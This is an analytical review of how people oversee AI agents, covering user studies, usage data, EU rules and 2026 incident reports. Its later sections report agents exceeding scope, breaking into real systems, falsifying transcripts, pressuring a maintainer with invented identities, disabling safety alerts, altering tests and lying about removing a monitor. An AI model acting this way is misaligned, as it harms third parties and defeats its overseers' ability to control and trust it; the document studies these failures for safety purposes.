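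For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the agent's normal display and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 of 48 with the redesign.

The published averages show that the two extra correct judgments came from participants rejecting two fewer right answers with the redesign. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they did catch an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the redesign instead of 271, although with so few people that difference could also be chance.

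The effect on confidence was less welcome:

| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer had some doubts about it. With the redesign, they were as confident as people who had accepted a correct one. Losing that doubt is a drawback, because doubt can lead someone to take a second look. One possible cause is that the redesign showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported as met, even when the agent was wrong.

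Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested a setup closer to pausing an agent mid-task. They built websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes that share the user's data. Participants did some tasks themselves and supervised an agent on others by watching a recording of it. They could pause the recording at any time, and they skipped ahead if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

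When people supervised the agent, they avoided ten of 16 kinds of deceptive design more often, four equally often and two less often, yet they reported noticing fewer of the tricks. Many simply ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. An operator can therefore stop the right run without knowing what is wrong with it. In ordinary work, the same habit would stop many harmless runs, so it makes sense only where stopping causes little trouble, as in the disk-space example.

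The participants' attention also narrowed to whatever the agent was looking at. One said of a product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones." An engineer who follows the disk-space agent step by step sees the folder sizes and then the deletion, with nothing to remind them of the step the agent skipped.

### Reading the reasoning

People have the same difficulty noticing what is missing when they read a model's written reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation and one text in which a model reasoned about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some texts were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or added an invented detail.

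| Text | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which wouldn't really be a failure to notice it.

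If the engineer read the disk-space agent's scratchpad exactly this well and stopped the agent after every suspected error, the reading would be worth about 0.19 when a problem took the form of a contradiction, but only 0.04 when it took the form of a missing step. False alarms cancel most of the benefit in the second case. (Moral judgments about pictures are a long way from server maintenance, so these values only illustrate the size of the difference.)

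Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models and also found that missing steps were the most common fault. Models were no better than people at finding them, catching between 30% and 68% when used as checkers. One model's detection rate rose to 90% when it was told to look specifically for omissions, but it then wrongly flagged half of the sound texts.

Readers also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded more certain, in 41% of the texts full of words like "clearly" and "definitely", compared with 47% of the neutral texts and 50% of those hedged with words like "might". Their trust in the model barely changed with the wording. An operator may therefore read "this is clearly an old backup" in a scratchpad less carefully than "this seems to be an old backup", although the folder's name is the evidence for both.

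Readers may also misjudge which parts of the reasoning mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took models' reasoning about simple maths problems. To find which earlier sentences a later one depended on, they removed the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later one again. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four options, the sentence that the later one depended on. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Education and experience with AI made no difference. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

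The test is a bit unfair to readers, though. In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote about what to find first instead of stating that each sprint was 60 metres. The sentence changed what came next, but it had little to do with how the model solved the problem, so a sensible reader would ignore it. People may therefore understand the argument in a scratchpad even if they do badly on this test. Still, the result suggests that an engineer who wants to know which line led to the deletion should replay the session without the suspected line instead of relying on reading the text.

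### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What people had to do | How often something was wrong | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuse a dangerous command | One prompt in a session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Find and fix a defect that passed the checks | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 visible failures | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Judge whether a finished answer was right | 4 of 8 answers | 54% |
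| Yan, approving every action | Block actions the user hadn't asked for | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |
| Park and colleagues | Say whether a text contained an error | Most of the texts | 39% to 69% |

The five results in the last column don't all measure the same skill. Anthropic's testers had to realise, without any warning, that one prompt deserved more attention than the ones before it. The command was meant to be plainly dangerous, so they didn't have to work anything out. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the checks were incomplete, but they had to think of a better test. The people who judged finished answers or reasoning texts were asked a direct question, so they already knew to look for an error.

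People generally caught more problems when problems were common or when someone had asked them to look. The tasks differ in too many other ways for the table to prove that this was the reason, but it fits the older research. An engineer answering the fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, while one who stops the agent because something seemed odd is already looking for a problem, more like the people in the last three rows. I expect engineers to catch more with the second kind of pause, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

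Real runs are also harder than most of these tests in that an operator can go for days without seeing a dangerous command. The habit of approving therefore has much longer to form than it did in a single paid session.

### Which interface changes helped

Some of the most promising evidence supports showing people the agent's unstated assumptions. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the specification had the best detection rate, and some participants used its list of assumptions to find errors. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea, tried while the agent was still running. Its tool, Sidecar, is a panel beside the agent's chat that lists choices the agent made without instructions from the user, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. Sidecar also suggests directions to explore and answers questions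 without interrupting the agent.

Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with it, compared with 35% without it. They also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. But they found the panel more mentally demanding. The study measured attention and opinions, not whether people caught more errors, and the programmers who missed silent defects were also paying attention.

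Other tools reorganise the reasoning text. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned long scratchpads into interactive diagrams with summaries that expand into the original text. Eighteen people understood the model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, from the diagrams than from the raw text. This helps an operator who has to read thousands of words during a pause. However, an operator can understand the agent's strategy and still miss its mistake, and the flowchart result suggests that a clear view of a reasonable strategy can reassure people who should be worried.

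In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) added automatic error flags to such diagrams. The flags caught 80% of the faulty sentences in a test set, but only 31% of the flagged sentences were faulty, so a reader would have to dismiss about two false flags for every real one. That may be acceptable if each flag takes a few seconds to check. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group and no count of the errors they found. The study of the redesigned display for web agents showed that people can like a tool and feel more confident without catching more errors.

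Showing people their own mistakes may work better than any of these displays. Halfway through *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised the defect when they checked, although they didn't check more often. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed fine, said, "I checked more thoroughly in the second round." Practice with the tasks could explain part of the improvement, and average confidence hardly changed. A company could still try something similar by putting harmless fake commands among its approval prompts and telling engineers afterwards which ones they had approved.

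Giving the decision to a classifier made the biggest difference in any of these experiments, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This leaves the operator with rare, serious decisions after long stretches in which the software handles everything else, which is close to the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. If people get worse with every prompt they answer, an operator who sees fewer prompts should at least be fresher for the ones that remain, although even the freshest of Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

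The approval prompt could also be more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools make clearer what an action will do and whether it can be undone. For the engineer, such a prompt might state that the command permanently deletes 400 GB and that no earlier command opened the folder. The second statement is more important because it shows the engineer that a step is missing. It should come from the tool log, not from the agent's own account, which was the source of the green ticks.

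## When people stop agents in practice: usage data and interviews

In the experiments on noticing, researchers had usually planted a problem for people to find. In ordinary work, people stop agents for many reasons besides looking for problems. Usage records from commercial products and interviews with developers give some idea of how often people do this and why.

### How often people interrupt

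Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Experienced users also let every action run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

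Anthropic argues that new users have little need to interrupt because they approve each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but 91% of their turns still run without an interruption.

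Longer turns could produce the whole rise in interruptions even if users were no more vigilant. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same and turns became 1.8 times as long, a rate of 5% per turn would become about 9%. Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals, since a new user can refuse a command at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

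Most turns are too short for much monitoring, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

Complex work also seems to get less supervision per step. In requests from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when none was.

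### What developers watch for

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They put their effort into writing instructions beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent and reviewing the finished code. The researchers think this was partly because the developers handed over small tasks that were easy to check at the end.

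When developers did notice trouble partway through, the cue was often indirect, such as a run that had gone on too long. One said that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent "starts doing random things". Timing a run takes almost no effort, but it wouldn't help the engineer with the nearly full server, whose agent reaches the deletion after a few quick steps that look sensible.

Some developers had also given up on correcting an agent mid-task. One found that an agent "doesn't get back on track" even with the right context, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. (In the replay experiments, too, corrections often didn't work.) An operator who always restarts needs to know that something is wrong, but may not need to know what until they rewrite the prompt.

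Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews are more than a year old. People who now leave agents running for an hour may watch them differently. Still, the interviews and Anthropic's data are compatible if experienced users mostly glance at the screen and react to obvious signs of trouble.

### What the stops are for

Anthropic had Claude infer the reasons for interruptions from a sample of 500,000. The most common were:

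| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

In 37% of interruptions (the first and last rows combined), the user was giving the agent information. No row covers stopping the agent to find out what it had done. Such stops could be among the remaining third of interruptions, which the published list leaves out. Claude also saw only the session, which doesn't record what the user was reading or thinking.

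A person who interrupts with a correction has usually noticed the problem already and pauses the agent to tell it what is wrong. The earlier formula for the value of a pause assumes that the engineer stops the agent first and then looks for a problem, which isn't the purpose of many real interruptions.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on how often people ask for information. In the study, twenty penetration testers, security specialists who look for weaknesses in a computer system with its owner's permission, each worked for eight hours with Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Two experts classified all 1,131 of the testers' interventions by purpose and compared the agent's direction of work before and after each one.

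| Purpose of the intervention | Share of interventions | Agent then changed or added a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steer: choose the next step | 48% | 45% |
| Constrain: restrict or stop the work | 21% | 46% |
| Inform: give the agent information | 17% | 26% |
| Approve: authorise a proposed action | 17% | 16% |
| Check: ask for information or verification | 13% | 18% |
| Correct: point out an error | 4% | 20% |

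(The shares add up to more than 100% because one intervention could have several purposes.)

Testers asked the agent for anything in only about one intervention in eight. That probably understates how much they learned, because in 54% of interventions they were responding to the agent and had often just read its account of what it had found. They restricted or stopped the agent in 39% of unprompted interventions, compared with 7% of those where they were responding to it.

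The agent carried on in the same direction after 65% of interventions and 82% of checks. But a check can be worthwhile even if the direction doesn't change. One tester thought a step was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the fault and adjusted its method. That tester and one other also asked their agents to look for anything missing from their reports, and both agents found results they had left out.

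An approval could also do harm. The testers had permission to examine only certain networks, but one agent proposed testing a network outside that limit and the tester selected the option. The agent treated this as authorisation and kept going even after it recognised that the original permission didn't cover the network. Of the 20 testers who used an agent, 15 went outside the permitted scope at least once, compared with 2 of 20 matched testers who worked without one. The testers with agents were actively involved, intervening about 57 times each on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that software should enforce such limits, for example by blocking network access. The study used one model in one test environment, and another model might stay within the limits more often.

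On everyday web tasks, users sometimes stop an agent because they had not yet worked out what they wanted. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people completing 20 tasks each with an agent. People stepped in to fix errors, to help with pages the agent couldn't operate, and to state preferences. Often they noticed that they had left a preference out of their instructions, such as a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent go against it.

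The researchers sorted the participants into four styles. Hands-off users rarely intervened, and hands-on users intervened often. Collaborative users stepped in early and briefly, then gave control back. Takeover users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves, so they were hardly stopping to check whether the agent should continue. The researchers chose the number of groups, and 20 people are too few to establish four types, but the differences show why an average interruption rate can mislead. A company whose staff interrupt 9% of turns may have a few people who intervene constantly and many who never do.

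### When the agent or a classifier stops first

Agents also stop to ask questions. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%) and, less often, getting approval or confirmation before an action (11%).

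Anthropic suggests that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as a planning mode could also affect how often it stops. The more serious limit for an operator is that a confident agent has no reason to ask. The disk-space agent would probably ask about a folder called `misc`, but not about one whose name suggested old backups.

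Guo and colleagues tried to make an agent stop where its user would have stepped in. They trained models on the recorded sessions to predict, before each action, whether the person would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. Its F1 score for predicting interventions was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for a rule that predicts an intervention at every step. Sixteen people who used an agent with this kind of prediction gave it ratings averaging 36.8% higher than those for the original agent. However, the researchers didn't randomise who used which version, and most of the 16 had never tried the original.

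Even a model that perfectly predicted when people intervene would miss the cases where they should have intervened but didn't. If engineers usually let plausible deletions through, a model trained on their behavior will learn not to interrupt them for one.

A classifier that judges the action itself avoids this problem. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes one in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and explains each block to the agent, which can often find a safer route without involving the user. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, and Anthropic says it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

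A prompt is more informative when it appears only after a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier caught 83% of real actions that overstepped what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At those rates, a flag would raise the probability of harm in the disk-space example from 0.5% to about 51%, so an engineer who saw only flagged deletions would have good reason to examine each one.

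The 83% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It could mistake "Free some disk space" for consent in the same way. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

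### Rejected plans and approved commands

Few people seem to review permission prompts carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

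It's tempting to conclude that plan review is the more informative pause, because it changes what happens next about thirteen times as often. But plans may simply be wrong more often. A rejection rate depends on both the reviewer and the material:

r = b × d + (1 − b) × f

where b is the share of items that deserve rejection, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose the same reviewer catches 80% of bad items and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, whether reading plans or commands. The reviewer would reject 3% of commands if 2.5% of them were bad, and 39% of plans if 48% of them were bad. Equal attention can therefore explain both figures.

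Half of all plans could plausibly need changes, because a plan may contain a dozen choices, any of which the user may dislike, while a command usually contains one. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated planning as a negotiation. They asked questions like "why do you think we need two classes?" and refined the answer over several rounds. For them, rejecting a plan was often a normal step towards a better one.

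Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than stopping the agent, because no work has been done yet. In the disk-space example, the engineer should stop the agent if the probability of harm is above 1%. If rejecting a plan is only a fifth as disruptive, the threshold falls to 0.2%. An engineer with the same doubts would then be right to reject more plans than commands.

The two rejection rates therefore don't show which review is better at catching problems. A fair test would plant the same flaw in a plan and in a command, have the same people review both, and measure false alarms as well as detections. The 39% rejection rate does show that reviewers don't approve every plan. That is some evidence against oversight theatre, though it would be stronger if rejected plans turned out to be worse than approved ones.

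A more basic weakness of plan review is that it comes before the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers assumed the agent had followed the plan and relied heavily on it when judging the finished work. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. But in the SWE-chat sessions, about a third of planned steps didn't appear in the log in the planned order.

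When the engineer sees a plan to "list folders by size, delete old backups, confirm free space," they have a good chance to add a step that checks whether anything is using the files. But they can't learn from the plan that one particular folder holds the live database, because the agent hasn't listed the folders yet. That information first becomes available around the time of the command, when people usually approve.

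### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

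Harm at that level or above, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Some may have kept manual approval on because their work was dangerous. Those who switched to auto mode by June, before it became the default, may also have differed from other users in experience or in the kind of project they worked on.

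Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, it would be 2.4%. The gap would come entirely from extra harmless flags in auto mode. Flagging could also bias the comparison against auto mode, and Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to tell which way the bias runs.

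"Manual approval" may not mean that a person read the harmful command. Many users in manual mode have broad rules that let commands run without an approval prompt, and auto mode sets those rules aside. Part of the gap between the modes may therefore come from commands that a classifier checks in auto mode but nobody checks in manual mode.

The result is in the same direction as that of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and it comes from real work, but it is weak evidence about how much harm auto mode prevents. August's change of default could allow a better comparison, because it moved many users to auto mode at once, regardless of their habits.

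### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to have a way to stop them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out this requirement with the Act's other rules on human oversight. High-risk systems include certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could be covered, but one that tidies a company's server probably wouldn't be.

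The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to:

- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
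- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the regulation postponed the part containing Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

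Article 14 does not explicitly require evidence that people learn anything by stopping a system. It sets no detection rate and doesn't require providers to test whether people notice a fault when they pause the system. A provider could argue that a working stop button, a readable log and a warning about automation bias are enough, even if users then approve 97% of prompts. A regulator could reply that oversight that never catches a fault isn't effective. Technical standards may settle what counts as effective, but by October 2026 only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

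The requirement for a safe state is more concrete, and an agent could easily fail it. If the engineer presses stop halfway through the deletion, the main agent halts, but the database has already lost some files and a background script may still be deleting others.

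## Incident reports: what the records showed and who was reading them

An operator needs a reason to stop an agent before a stop button is useful. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of agents that broke into real systems, targeted real people or switched off safety alerts. In every case, records of the agents' actions existed at the time. The accounts give some idea of who was reading those records and how long the agents kept going.

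### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can develop a working attack on flawed software. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

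The agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

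The agents described much of this openly in their transcripts. One agent that found the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" METR reports that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. But no monitor was reading their reasoning during the runs, because OpenAI mostly used its reasoning monitors on employees' coding agents, not on research tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

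People at OpenAI had seen other signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

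On 5 July, after the server failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had internet access and a new message board.

People had read some of the evidence, but it hadn't led them to end the tests. OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The setting may have made it harder to see, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like hackers, so a network scan doesn't look like much of a warning.

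The alert that led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. It concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

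### Altered transcripts and a large investigation

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the record showed one command while the machine ran another. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and the two may be describing different logs. Either way, an operator should trust a tool log less when the agent controls the machine that runs its commands. The harness still writes the log, but the agent may be able to change what a command does.

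The investigation took far more time and resources than an operator would have during a pause. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 of free access to AI models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They were then able to reconstruct how hundreds of agents divided up tasks and why they joined the attack. An operator who only had to decide whether to stop the test could have done so from one transcript of an agent that had found the board.

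### Malicious code for a real project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a second incident from the same month. In a test that AISI ran 122 times, agents tried to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

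In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, who had none of AISI's records, recognized that the code was malicious and refused it.

AISI's transcripts recorded the agents' activity from 25 July onwards, but AISI had no monitoring for watching the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of the test machines. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, quickly found the malicious submission and ended all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since said it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

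Investigating why the agent had done this took much longer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) almost three months later. They rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 in it and questioned the model about what the task allowed. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

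An operator reading the scratchpad during the original run might therefore have found a confident statement that the maintainer wasn't real. But the operator would have known that the internet connection was real and could have looked up the project. The operator didn't need to work out what the agent believed before stopping it.

### Alerts that no one received

In a third set of cases, the agents were doing ordinary work for OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) summarises two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October.

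In the first, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from a workplace chat into test tasks, and told it not to post anything in the chat. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received them. In its report to the researcher, the agent wrote that it had sent no messages, but it didn't mention the alerts.

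In the second incident, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy some code from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. When it passed the job to a sub-agent, it softened the instruction to "as appropriate", and both agents took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The agent reported that the work was done and didn't mention the change. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

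The user had asked the right question and received a false answer. The experiments on questioning suggest that such a question is most useful when the operator can check the answer elsewhere. Running the project's tests could have misled the user further, because the altered test would pass because of the monitor's absence. The code changes were the reliable evidence, since they showed both the missing monitor and the altered test.

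Neither run stopped automatically, and OpenAI gave neither case the severity rating that pages its security team immediately. It's unclear how long the second change went unnoticed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the removal to 6 October, while ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives that as the date it was discovered.

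OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for either case. It plans to restart agents from the same point many times, examine their activations, and build paired tests to distinguish a tendency to evade monitoring from a failure to understand why monitoring matters. Users couldn't do any of this during a pause, but they could put the monitor back without knowing the agent's motive.

### A real website in a simulated exercise

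In a fourth case, the transcript might have looked entirely normal. In a post on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise run by the security company Irregular. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that there was no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the environment connected, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

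Someone reading along would have seen an agent attacking the target it had been given. As with the folder of supposed old backups, the text was consistent but wrong about the world outside it. Anthropic reports four incidents with a similar cause, in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access.

The tool log may still have contained a clue, such as an address on the public internet. Anthropic looked for signs of this kind when it later searched its transcripts for similar cases. An operator would also have needed to know how the environment was set up, because someone who trusted the instructions could have mistaken a public address for a simulated one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have access to system documentation and information about an agent's tools as well as its activity logs, and an operator would have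 needed the same access here.

### Whether a pause would have helped

The last column of this table contains judgements, all made with the advantage of knowing what happened next.

| Moment of the pause | What the operator could have found | Would it have informed the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June, after the network alert | Isolated agents exchanging messages and using a server to reach the network | Yes, and responders found this but let the run continue |
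| OpenAI, evening of 8 July | An agent's excitement at finding other agents | Yes, if the operator paused one of the agents that had found the board |
| AISI, as the agent was about to submit the code | A pending submission to a real public project | Very likely |
| OpenAI, 3 October, before the alerts went off | The agent's change of mind and the sub-agent's warning | Probably, if the operator read the messages between the two agents |
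| OpenAI, second October case, at the final report | The missing monitor and the altered test | Only if the user read the code changes |
| Irregular, at the first contact with the website | A public internet address | Probably not, unless the operator checked the network settings |

The condition in the second row is hard to meet. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that just over 50 had found the message board within a few hours of the first message. If there were 20,000 agents, a random pause would have had a 0.25% chance of landing on one of those 50. The operator would have needed about 1,200 random pauses for a 95% chance of finding one. A monitor that reads every transcript avoids this problem and can flag which agent a person should look at.

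In both July incidents, most of the delay came before anyone looked closely at the right records. At OpenAI, more than eight days passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face and the decisive alert, and another five and a half hours passed before the first stops. At AISI, the activity went on for up to three days before the alert, and the team ended it within an hour of the alert. Reading the records earlier could have saved days, compared with the hours that quicker shutdown tools would have saved.

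OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a reasoning monitor finds something concerning. If paged staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to justify that decision.

This kind of monitoring can also lead to a pause for an ordinary user. OpenAI describes a monitor for long runs that follows the whole session, can pause it and asks the user to take a closer look. The user then has a specific reason to be suspicious, which people approving routine commands usually lack. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* notes that its monitor works asynchronously, so an action may be complete before the warning appears, and even a minute's delay would be too long if the agent is about to delete a database.

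### The limits of case reports

These cases reveal little about how often agents misbehave or how often people catch them, because undiscovered incidents go unreported and some discovered ones stay private. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already shared.

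Collections of incidents have the same gap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes nothing would not appear in the list, so these counts don't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave more than other companies' agents.

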